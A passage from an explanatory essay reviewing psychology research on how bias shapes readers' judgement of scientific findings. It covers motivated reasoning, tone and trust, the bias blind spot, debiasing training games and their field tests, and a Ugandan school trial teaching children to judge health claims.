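| Data cannot answer this question | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| The sample is too small | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Talking to a few people would be better than numbers | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| The researchers are unintelligent | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| The researchers use high intelligence to manipulate people | 0.55 | 1.14 |
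| This is old news | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| This is preposterous | 0.68 | 1.78 |

Some of these complaints contradict each other, such as that the researchers are stupid and that they are brilliantly manipulative, or that a finding is old news and that it is preposterous. Clark and colleagues call this "overkill", with readers using every available defence at once. Their design supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that offended readers agreed with whichever complaint they were offered. Each participant saw only one complaint from each contradictory pair about a given study, so nobody could endorse both about the same study.

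Other comments came from two guides to obstruction. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's list of tricks for winning arguments inspired the comment that the researchers were bigots. The other guide, a manual for citizen saboteurs that the CIA declassified in 2008, recommends referring everything to committees. Offended readers were more inclined to agree that a committee should evaluate the findings before publication.

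The conservatives' average shift was more than twice the liberals' (1.09 points against 0.46), but this is poor evidence that conservatives are more biased. It comes from a single topic, and in the second experiment only liberals became significantly more likely to say that data could not answer the question. Reactions varied a good deal by topic. The last experiment also included an abstract on mentoring, in which protégés gained more from male mentors in one version and from mentors of their own sex in the other. The version favouring male mentors led more people to call the researchers unintelligent and the findings preposterous, but it had almost no effect on complaints about sample size or unclear writing.

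Clark and colleagues admit that prior beliefs could explain part of the pattern. Someone with good reason to think conservatives are the more intolerant group should be surprised by a study that finds the opposite, and may reasonably want a larger sample before accepting it. The replication forecasts give this some support, since findings that lay people thought implausible did tend to fail to replicate. Prior beliefs are a much weaker reason to call the writing unclear, because swapping "liberals" and "conservatives" doesn't make a sentence harder to read. That complaint is the study's best evidence of motivated judgement, although it nearly disappeared in the second experiment.

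Participants also chose among objections the researchers had written, so the experiments do not show what people would say unprompted. The paper discloses that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, provided part of the funding and that members of its faculty network suggested some of the complaints to test.

These results are awkward for anyone who relies on warning signs. Small samples, obscure writing and untrustworthy authors are all standard grounds for doubting a study, but readers can think they see these faults because they dislike the conclusion. In that case, the complaint reflects the reader much more than the study. Readers can check for this by asking whether they would count the same fault against a finding they liked. Someone who calls a survey of 1,278 people too small should consider whether that sample would have been enough had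 the result gone the other way. The main objection to the PACE trial easily passes this test, because a recovery threshold below the entry limit would be a fault even if the trial had found the therapies useless.

An objection that passes this test is consistent but may still be wrong. Someone who thinks all surveys are worthless will reject them whether or not they like the results, and will be wrong about many of them. Asking about the opposite result can't detect this kind of blanket suspicion.

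### What a harsh tone does to trust

Readers also react to how a scientist argues, even when the argument stays the same. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, had people watch a scientific debate online. One debater, introduced as either a scientist or a lobbyist, spoke either neutrally or aggressively. For example, the neutral version had "a series of methodological mistakes" and the aggressive version had "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes".

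Viewers trusted the aggressive speaker less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less from the debate. They also trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist, but found his information equally credible. Lobbying may have been a better reason than aggression to doubt a speaker's information, since evidence from the wireless-radiation dispute links industry support to reassuring results.

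In *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021) asked 222 trainee teachers in Germany to imagine that their head teacher wanted an opinion on PAVLOV, a fictional computer program for learning vocabulary. The trainees read a newspaper article in which two educational scientists argued about the program. The article had two versions. The experts' arguments were word for word the same in both, but in one the reporter described both experts as rude, changing "Völkel replied" to "Völkel retorted aggressively".

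| Rating | Neutral article | Hostile article | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conflict is personal (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Experts' benevolence (1 to 7) | 4.77 | 4.05 | 0.76 |
| Experts' integrity (1 to 7) | 4.76 | 4.05 | 0.65 |
| Experts' expertise (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.79 | 0.27 |
| The school should use PAVLOV (1 to 100) | 63.0 | 62.2 | 0.04 |

Hostility made the experts look much less honest and well-meaning, and slightly less competent, but it had practically no effect on what readers thought of the program. Contrary to what Tkotz and colleagues had expected, the hostile article did not make readers' opinions more extreme or more confident. Readers noticed the substantive reasons for the disagreement equally well in both versions. The results may differ from those of the 2019 experiment because both of these experts were hostile, so their tone gave readers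 no reason to prefer either side.

Both experiments tested whether tone changes trust. Because they used the same arguments in every tone, they could not show whether tone is related to error.

Enthusiastic language can also reduce trust in a speaker. *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* (König and Jucks, 2020) found that people trusted the writer of online health advice less when the advice contained many positive adjectives. It made no significant difference whether the writer worked for a university or a lobbying organisation. In a related experiment, *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, enthusiastic wording lowered ratings of expertise and credibility. This distrust may have some justification, since Herzenstein's team found more positive words in the papers that failed to replicate.

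Tkotz and colleagues cite two studies in which questioning a researcher's motives damaged the researcher's credibility as much as questioning the data. Anger from readers may do less harm. In a more recent German experiment with 301 people, an angry comment under a scientist's social media post about long COVID did not by itself reduce trust in the scientist. Readers' earlier views on the seriousness of COVID-19 strongly predicted their trust.

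Trust in a scientist can also depend on who disagrees with them. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) describes an experiment in which a second person disputed a scientist's claim. Trust in the scientist averaged 5.83 when the critic was an expert in the subject and 6.54 when the critic's expertise was in something else. A critic's vested interest made a smaller difference (6.32 with one, 6.05 without). Only the more scientifically literate participants were sensitive to either fact. They were relying on things that can be looked up, but the experiment, like the ones on tone, measured trust and not accuracy.

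The experiments give critics a practical reason to be polite, because a rude critic who is right may persuade fewer people. Some scientists still think discussing tone is a distraction. During a quarrel over harsh criticism in psychology, Yarkoni (2016) argued in *There is no “tone” problem in psychology* that nothing was wrong with the field's general tone. Even if something were, he wrote, discussing it in vague general terms would be counterproductive.

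### Seeing bias in other people

The *bias blind spot* is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named it in 2002. They described several common biases and asked people how prone they were to each, compared with the average American. People generally rated themselves less prone. Any one of them could have been right, but most people can't be less biased than the typical person. Those who had rated themselves better than average then read how the tendency to do so might have affected their ratings, and most still insisted that they were accurate.

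Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by what they say and do, but judge themselves by looking inward for any sense of having been unfair. Bias rarely produces such a feeling, so they find nothing and conclude that they were objective. Presumably many of Clark's participants sincerely thought the abstract was badly written. Their bias shows only when someone compares them with people who read the other version, and a reader at home has no such comparison.

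Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that students who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had bias blind spots at least as large as other students'. Students who liked careful, open-minded thinking did not have smaller blind spots either. Students with no blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so the abler students were probably not just judging correctly that they were less biased. Admitting one's own bias is therefore not enough to remove it.

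### Whether skill with numbers makes bias worse

A more alarming theory is that clever people use their skill to defend what their side believes. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), which showed people the results of an invented study, either of a skin cream or of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and asked what they meant. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example of the problem.

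| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Many people see that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. The right answer comes from comparing the shares in the last column, which participants did not see. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it, so in these invented figures gun control is associated with less crime. Other participants got a version with the opposite answer.

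People with better numerical skills did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, their advantage largely disappeared when the right answer was unwelcome to their side, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones. If that were generally true, teaching people statistics would make public disputes worse.

The result has mostly failed to replicate. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six that failed to, and three that got mixed results. The original researchers had replied that some of the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, twice the size of the original sample, after one of the original researchers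 confirmed that it would meet this objection. They tested gun control and four other divisive topics.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numerical skill improved accuracy just as much whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was larger among less numerate participants, though not significantly so. Only taxation showed something like the original pattern, and the effect was not statistically significant there either.

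This experiment also bears on the problem of prior beliefs in Clark's work. Stagnaro and colleagues had asked people for their views on the topic beforehand, and after they controlled for those views, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was still 8.1 points. So political loyalty seems to affect judgement beyond what people already believe about the facts, though being good with numbers doesn't increase the effect.

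Other studies found similar results but left some questions open. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically charged numerical information*, found a partisan pattern that did not depend on numerical skill. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) found that more numerate people were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changes how much people's own attitudes sway them. People who enjoy thinking hard were no less swayed by their attitudes than others.

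Making the problem easier seems to help more than having clever readers. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants a similar table about whether Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affect support for extremism. A text explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Baker's team had earlier kept the raw counts but made the differences between them more obvious, which raised accuracy but hardly changed the bias. At least some of the time, people seem to fall back on their beliefs when they don't know what else to do with the numbers.

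### Considering the opposite

The standard remedy is to tell people to "consider the opposite". Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, started from the idea that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 students in all.

In 1979, Lord and two colleagues showed students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side thought the study supporting its view was better done, and both became more convinced of their views. In a 1984 version of the experiment, the researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite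 result.

The appeal to be fair had no noticeable effect. The students who considered the opposite result judged the two studies much more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme. This fits the blind spot, since people who already think they are being fair see nothing to correct. Asking about the opposite result gives them a specific task, the same comparison that Clark's team made between groups of readers.

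The other experiment was about how people test an impression of someone's personality. People who want to find out whether a stranger is an extrovert tend to choose questions that would make almost anyone sound like one, such as "What would you do to liven up a party?" Prompting students to think about the opposite trait made their questions less one-sided, and again worked better than telling them to be fair.

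Later work extended the method to *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Psychologists asked car experts to value a used car after a customer had suggested a price. Experts who first gave reasons why that price might be wrong were still influenced by it, but less than the others were.

The instruction can also backfire if it asks for too much. In research on hindsight (the feeling, after an event, that one could have predicted it), people read about a historical battle and listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten found the task hard and saw the actual outcome as more predictable than those asked for two did, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. A reader testing a first impression should probably look for only one or two good reasons against it.

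The 1984 experiment measured whether students treated two studies evenly, not how well they judged the studies' quality. Students could be even-handed while rating both too harshly or both too kindly. Asking about the opposite result also helps only if the reader can recognise a fault. Someone who doesn't know to compare 223 out of 298 with 107 out of 128 could conscientiously imagine the reverse conclusion and still misread the table.

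## A training game against bias and its test on business students

Considering the opposite works when an experimenter tells people to do it at the right moment, but nobody tells them to in everyday life. Researchers have therefore looked for training that people will keep using on their own. *Debiasing training* is instruction or practice meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement, and for a long time its record was poor. Physicians, like untrained patients, change which treatment they prefer when they see results as survival rates instead of death rates, and philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as academics without that training. Many psychologists concluded that people can correct a bias when a teacher prompts them but will show it again in other settings.

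In 2005 a presidential commission reported that US intelligence analysts had discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, because it did not fit what they already believed. This gave IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, a practical reason to try again. It picked six biases that it thought affected all intelligence analysis and paid for experiments on reducing them with a single lesson.

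### The search for Terry Hughes

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two computer games, comparing each with a video on the same three biases. The first game and video covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error (attributing people's behaviour to their character when their situation would explain it). The second game and video covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how probable something is by how typical it looks) and social projection (assuming that other people share one's thoughts and feelings).

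In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour, Terry Hughes, who is caught up in a fraud at the drug company where she works. The player makes decisions on thin evidence, in situations designed to bring out the biases. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases and give real examples, such as the mistake about Iraq. Players then learn how biased their own decisions were and answer practice questions with immediate feedback. The videos last half an hour, about half as long as the games. They explain the same biases and remedies, but without practice or feedback.

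The game teaches people to avoid confirmation bias through three kinds of problem. One is a card puzzle. In its best-known version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over to test the rule are A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose A and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule. In another problem, a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour has turned out well, and the player must find out whether the honey was the reason. The right test is to bake it again, replacing only the honey with sugar. In the third, players test an impression of someone's personality, as Lord's students did in 1984.

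In Pittsburgh, 243 people completed the first experiment and 238 the second. The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of them to a game and the rest to a video. Everyone took a bias test beforehand, immediately afterwards, and online eight weeks later (twelve in the second experiment), with different questions each time. The table shows how far scores fell from the first test, in standard deviations.

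| Bias | Game, at once | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, at once | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

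In the first experiment, players' overall bias scores fell by 46% immediately after the game and were still 35% lower after eight weeks. For people who watched the video, the reductions were 19% and 20%. In the second experiment, the game's advantage over the video was smaller, and after twelve weeks it was clear only for social projection.

Naming a bias and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills. Right after the lesson, people who watched the first video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising the three biases and telling them apart. People who played the game scored 59, although they committed the biases less. Two months later both groups scored near 50, up from about 35 at the start.

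These results probably overstate the training's effect, because neither experiment had an untrained group. People can improve on a bias test just by having taken one before. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. Those participants were also less biased eight weeks later, though the games had a larger effect.

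Practice with the test may also explain part of one Pittsburgh result. On the kinds of confirmation-bias problem that the game had taught, players' improvement shrank from 0.78 standard deviations right after the game to 0.24 after eight weeks. On three kinds it had not taught, the improvement only fell from 0.79 to 0.65. Morewedge and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalises, but it is odd that the benefit should last better on problems the game had not taught. Half of the players in that experiment played only the first level, and their bias fell by about as much as that of people who finished the game.

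The study also has more routine weaknesses. Answers to the anchoring questions were so inconsistent with one another that Korteling and colleagues call the results for that bias meaningless. About a fifth of the participants missed the last test. Some of the researchers had helped design the games, though an independent group checked the analysis.

### A racing team with an engine problem

All these participants knew they were being tested. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) studied whether people would use the training when they did not know they were being tested. HEC Paris, a business school, offered its graduate students a free session that it said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and 316 of 318 signed up. In the session, they played the Terry Hughes game for 80 to 100 minutes.

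In the same weeks, each student solved a business case in an ordinary class. The syllabus did not mention the case, different teachers ran it, and nobody connected it with the game. Students who had already played the game counted as trained, and the rest served as the comparison group. After excluding 26 people who might have known the case, the researchers had 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

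The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in very cold weather. Each student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. Withdrawing would cost a large sum for certain, while racing pays well unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed before, and on its own it shows no clear link between temperature and failure. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races in which the engine did not fail. Only students who compare the two can see that failure is almost certain at that day's temperature. A student who already leans towards racing can stop at the first graph and see no reason to withdraw.

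Among the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, against 58.8% of the trained ones. Sellier and colleagues originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to make the worse choice. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the publisher's website now gives 19%, without comment. The new figure is right, since the gap of 13.4 percentage points is 18.6% of 72.2. None of the usual ways of comparing the two groups gives 29% (the odds of racing, for example, were 45% lower), so the original may have been a slip for 19%. The abstract had changed by August 2021, when Korteling and colleagues quoted the lower number. The Association for Psychological Science's news item about the study, *Debiasing Your Decisions*, still gives 29%.

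Even the corrected percentage makes the result sound larger than it is. If the gap is real and due to the game, about 13 in 100 students chose differently because of it, and 59 in 100 still chose to race. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24 percentage points.

Students chose their own sessions rather than being assigned to groups at random, so those who chose early ones may have been more careful to begin with. The trained group scored higher on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, which could mean they were already more careful or could be an effect of the game. But the gap in decisions to race remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for that test, grades and admission scores, none of which predicted who would race. It grew when they looked only at students who had played shortly before or after the case, who ought to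 be more alike. Among the 50 who played within a day of it, 50.0% of the trained students raced, compared with 85.7% of the untrained. This is fairly good evidence that the early players were not simply better students, although 50 people is a small sample and the researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among students who had trained no more than 11 days before the case, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of the 57 students who had trained at least 43 days before. The second group raced only 9 percentage points less often than the untrained students, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference between the two trained groups was not significant either, though the news item calls the effect "equally strong" in both.

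Students also had to justify their decision in writing, and two coders counted the arguments without knowing which students had trained. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 versus 2.07 on average) and slightly more against it (1.23 versus 1.08), though the second difference could be due to chance. They were also no more likely to discuss temperature, the one fact that settled the matter. The game seems to have made students less inclined to give reasons for racing, without clearly making them better at finding the evidence against it.

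The result could therefore reflect general caution rather than better judgment. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, whether they chose to race or withdraw. Sellier and colleagues found that confidence did not explain the choice to withdraw, but a person can be cautious about money and still be sure of the decision. The study used only one case, in which racing was the wrong choice. A second case, in which the data favoured racing, would have separated the two explanations. If trained students had withdrawn from that race too, the game would have taught them something like blanket suspicion.

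### National risk analysts

Six years later, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used the racing case as the lesson. The researchers worked with experts who assess threats such as floods, pandemics and terrorism for a European government that they agreed not to name. In the autumn of 2022, 71 of these analysts, more than half of all those in the country, took part at a conference. The researchers also tested 118 master's students from three universities during their risk-related courses. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a scripted lecture on biases, followed by the racing case as a group exercise. Participants answered questions on confirmation bias and the bias blind spot before and after the training, some about national risks and some about everyday matters.

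Confirmation bias fell by about the same amount in both groups, and the bias blind spot fell by less. Both biases persisted after the training. The analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the confirmation-bias questions, and the students to more than 45%.

The analysts were less biased than the students from the start. The researchers had expected this on questions about national risk but not on the everyday ones. They suggest that expertise reduces bias more widely than psychologists had thought. Another possibility is that governments choose people who are already less biased. Years of work experience did not predict how biased a participant was. Neither did prior knowledge of cognitive biases, which 47% of the analysts and 10% of the students reported having.

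Like the 2015 experiments, this study had no untrained group for comparison. The analysts also took both tests on the same day, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Only 56 analysts completed both tests, partly because others arrived late or had to leave early. The researchers recommend the training as a cheap way to improve national risk assessments, but they did not examine whether the analysts' assessments of risks such as floods or pandemics became more accurate.

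### How typical these results are

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of what such training usually achieves. It covers 54 randomised trials in educational settings, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 trials that allowed an estimate, trained students committed biases less often than control groups, by 0.26 standard deviations (the effect size, g), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.39.

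An effect of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. On a test with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 15, the training would add about four points. A randomly chosen trained student would be less biased than a randomly chosen untrained student about 57% of the time.

The natural logarithm of the business-case odds ratio is 0.60. Multiplying it by 0.55 converts the result to the same scale and gives an effect of about 0.33 standard deviations, well inside the range that Swaryandini and colleagues found.

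| Measure | Comparison | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation-bias questions, right after the game | Same people before | 1.09 | Morewedge and colleagues |
| Confirmation-bias questions, eight weeks later | Same people before | 0.58 | Morewedge and colleagues |
| Blind-spot questions, days or weeks after the game | Untrained students | 0.50 | Sellier and colleagues |
| Racing case, days or weeks after the game | Untrained students | 0.33 | Sellier and colleagues |
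| Bias tasks in education trials | Control groups | 0.26 | Swaryandini and colleagues |

The first two rows are not strictly comparable with the others because they measure change within the same people. Still, the effect tends to be smaller when the test is less like the lesson and when there is an untrained comparison group.

Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that its design might have distorted the result or its report left out details needed to rule this out. They also saw signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

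In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post named after Elon Musk's tweet recommending that young people be taught 50 biases, two of the reviewers describe which lessons worked. Games were more effective than lectures, lessons on several biases were more effective than lessons on one, and feedback worked well against overconfidence. But confirmation bias, which matters most when people read scientific disputes, "proved almost impossible to budge". Students could understand it and still look for evidence that agreed with them.

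The successes against confirmation bias in Pittsburgh, Paris and the analysts' conference don't necessarily contradict this. Korteling and colleagues point out that the Paris researchers defined the bias narrowly, as testing a hypothesis only in ways that could confirm it. Players may have learned a specific technique, asking what would prove the hypothesis wrong. They could apply it to a card puzzle or an engine and still remember, favour and seek out whatever suits their existing views on other subjects.

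### What lasts and what carries over

*Retention* is how much of a training effect remains after weeks, months or years. *Transfer* is the use of a trained skill on tasks or in settings unlike those used in training. Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that had measured bias at least two weeks after training, or had measured transfer in realistic behaviour without telling participants. They found 12 studies, which reported 17 experiments.

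Eleven of the 12 studies tested games or videos, mostly on the six biases that IARPA had chosen. Most found that the games still reduced bias after eight or twelve weeks, and by more than the videos did. Three of the four studies that compared one session with two found some advantage for playing twice. But Shaw and colleagues' game did not reduce the bias blind spot, though a similar game had done so in an earlier study. In Rhodes's second experiment, two of three games beat the video at first, but none did after twelve weeks. Lee and colleagues found that a game was no better than a slideshow lecture, and that only the two together still had their full effect four weeks later.

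The twelfth study used no game. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) taught 154 people about ten biases, either by explaining them or by having people notice that problems with different stories had the same structure. After four weeks, the second method had reduced errors on four statistical biases taken together, one of which involves tables like the one on gun control and crime, but there was no lasting improvement on any single bias. Of the people taught by this method, 58% said they remembered making a decision differently because of the lessons on the statistical biases, compared with 32% of those who were only given explanations. Such memories are weak evidence of transfer.

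Only the Paris experiment met the reviewers' standard for transfer. Korteling and colleagues dismissed it as marginal, partly because they misread the 19% as the share of students to whom the training had transferred, when it was a reduction relative to the untrained group. Their overall conclusion, that there was not yet enough evidence that such training substantially helps people in real life, does not depend on that mistake. They also have their own theory to defend, that many biases come from the basic workings of the brain and are therefore hard to remove.

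Longer teaching may work better. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 students at a large American state university, some in a semester-long critical thinking class and the rest in other philosophy classes. (This is the philosopher Michael Bishop, not Dorothy Bishop, who criticized the wireless-radiation article.) The class taught five rules, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone and ignoring money already spent when deciding what to do next. For each rule, students started with a case that nearly everyone gets right and committed to following the rule. The teachers then mixed in harder cases for the rest of the semester and reminded students of their commitment when they broke the rule.

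The class reduced four of the five biases by more than 0.80 standard deviations, and the difference remained 16 months later on new questions. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck means good luck is due. An earlier study by the same team had not ruled out that students had merely become more sceptical, so the researchers added a check for this. The main weakness is that the study compared existing classes, so students who chose critical thinking may have differed from the rest in ways that a test at the start of the semester would not reveal. The survey also tested the same rules the class had taught.

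### From bias tests to scientific disputes

In a University of Queensland (2025) news release about the pooled trials, Swaryandini linked bias to echo chambers and conspiracy theories and suggested that tackling it early would help. This is a reasonable hope, but it goes beyond what the trials tested. In their paper, Swaryandini and colleagues describe the effect on real-world decisions as an open question.

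A reader who does better on a bias test could still fail to judge a dispute better. They first have to notice that a claim needs testing, which they may not do if the claim is welcome. They must then find the evidence against it, which was a graph in the same handout in the racing case but would have taken a search in the beta-amyloid case. Finally, they have to judge what the evidence means, which may take knowledge that no lesson on bias provides, such as whether a laboratory's reagents can tell two proteins apart.

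The educational psychologist John Sweller doubts that general training can overcome this last difficulty. He told EducationHQ, an Australian education news site, that people can think critically about something because they "have a lot of knowledge about it". Michael Noetel, one of the researchers who pooled the trials, replies that students can and should learn how to make sound decisions. The Paris result partly supports Noetel, because the trained students did better without any special knowledge of engines. But the case supplied all the facts they needed, which a reader of a scientific dispute lacks. PACE supports him better, since spotting the changed recovery threshold took no medical knowledge.

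A few studies come closer to testing this skill. In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025), researchers showed 1,026 American Democrats and Republicans true and false political news items. Participants who first did an exercise on their own bias reported fewer memories of events that never happened, especially events that suited their party. At Indiana University, Ben Motz and colleagues tested whether practice helps people spot common fallacies in claims that seem reasonable at first, according to EdSurge's *Improving Critical Thinking May Take Practice* (2021). The critical thinking class used the real empirical dispute over whether the death penalty deters murder as an example of a causal question that students might settle by ideology. The dispute was teaching material, and the researchers measured how well students applied the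 five rules.

Neither these experiments nor the 12 studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed measured whether training makes people better at telling which side of a scientific dispute has the sounder case. A suitable test would randomly assign people to training or to an unrelated lesson, wait some months, and then, without mentioning the training, give them sound and unsound claims on subjects they care about. Half of the sound claims and half of the unsound ones should suit their politics. The researchers would need to count correct acceptances as well as correct rejections, which the Paris experiment could not do with a single case. If the effect were as small as 0.26, they would need about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Studies of school lessons on health claims come closer to testing this skill, because the pupils learn to question the same kind of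 claims that appear on the test.

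## School lessons on judging health claims in Uganda and India

Informed Health Choices, a programme developed by researchers in Uganda, Norway and other countries, teaches people to judge claims about medical treatments. The researchers define a treatment as anything people do to stay well or get better, including drinking herbal tea and having an operation. They started with Ugandan children aged 10 to 12. *Learning to make informed health choices*, the plan for a later pilot study in Barcelona, explains that this was partly because many children leave school after the primary years and because children resist changes to their beliefs less than adults do.

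### Twelve ideas and a test

*Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve "key concepts" that the researchers chose with the help of Ugandan teachers. Six are about the basis for a claim: treatments can do harm; one person's experience is a poor guide to what a treatment does; a treatment isn't necessarily good just because many people have used it for a long time; it isn't necessarily good just because it is new or expensive; an expert's opinion is not enough by itself; and people with something to gain may mislead.

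Five more concepts are about fair comparisons. To tell what a treatment does, you have to compare it with something else. The groups should be alike apart from the treatment, and if possible people should not know which treatment they are getting. Small studies can mislead, and so can a single study. The last concept is that most treatments have both good and bad effects. A pupil who had learned these concepts could have questioned the PACE trial, because its participants knew which treatment they were getting.

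Each child got an exercise book and a textbook with a comic story about John and Julie, who learn the concepts along with the reader. The textbook was in English, with a glossary in Luganda and Swahili. Teachers attended a two-day workshop and then taught nine 80-minute lessons in one term.

The test had 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each concept. A child who guessed every answer would get 39% right on average. The pass mark was 13 correct answers, which roughly one in ten children would reach by guessing.

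A question from the follow-up a year later, which did not count towards the score, shows the reasoning the children had to use. Children recalled the last treatment claim they had heard, said what it was based on, and then said how sure they were that it was true. If the claim was an aunt saying that a herbal tea cured her cough, the right answer would be "not very sure", because she is relying on personal experience and might have recovered anyway.

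| What the claim was based on | Answer the researchers accepted |
|---|---|
| Someone's personal experience | Not very sure, the reason was not good |
| What an expert said | Not very sure, the reason was not good |
| A study comparing treatments | Very sure, the reason was good; or not very sure, the reason was not good |
| Something else | Not very sure, the reason was not good |
| The child could not tell | Not very sure, the reason is unknown |

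Children who had taken the lessons were 7.6 percentage points more likely to give an accepted answer. But a child who always answered "not very sure, the reason was not good" would be right in four of the five cases, so this question hardly distinguishes children who judge claims carefully from those who doubt every claim.

### The trial in Ugandan primary schools

The researchers randomly assigned 60 schools in central Uganda to the lessons and 60 to carry on as usual. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (2017), published in *The Lancet*, reports the first results, and a 2020 paper with the same main title adds the results after a year. Both abstracts give 6,383 children in the taught schools and 4,430 in the control schools, but the control figure includes only the children who took the first test, out of 6,256 enrolled.

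| | Taught, end of term | Control, end of term | Taught, one year | Control, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of enrolled children tested | 90% | 71% | 62% | 45% |
| Average score | 62.4% | 43.1% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| Passed (13 of 24) | 69.0% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| Mastered the concepts (20 of 24) | 18.6% | 0.9% | 28.9% | 4.9% |

These are large effects. The one-year gap in average scores is about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 in the pooled trials of lessons on cognitive bias. However, the paper makes the one-year gap in pass rates look larger than it was, reporting an adjusted difference of 39.5 percentage points when the simple difference is 28.6. The team calculated the adjusted figure from an odds ratio in a way that implies a control pass rate of about 41%.

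The gap narrowed over the year because the control children improved more than the taught children, and Nsangi and colleagues could not explain why. They considered practice from the first test, growing older and better reading, but thought none of these explanations likely. Missing test results are a more general concern, since fewer than half of the control pupils took the second test. Under the researchers' worst-case assumptions about the absent pupils, the gap in average scores shrinks from 16.7 points to 6.4. They think this case unlikely, because the absent control pupils would have to be as good as the best of the taught ones.

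Fair comparisons were the hardest part. After a year, 32.0% of the taught children correctly answered both questions on the need for a comparison, against 10.3% of the control group. On the need for similar groups, the figures were 29.3% and 12.1%. The lessons helped a good deal, but most children still had not learned the ideas that matter most when two studies disagree. More of the taught children, 67.6%, got both questions on expert opinion right. The test also covered a concept missing from the lessons, that an outcome can follow a treatment without the treatment causing it. Taught children did better on that too (36.4% against 27.3%), which is modest evidence of transfer.

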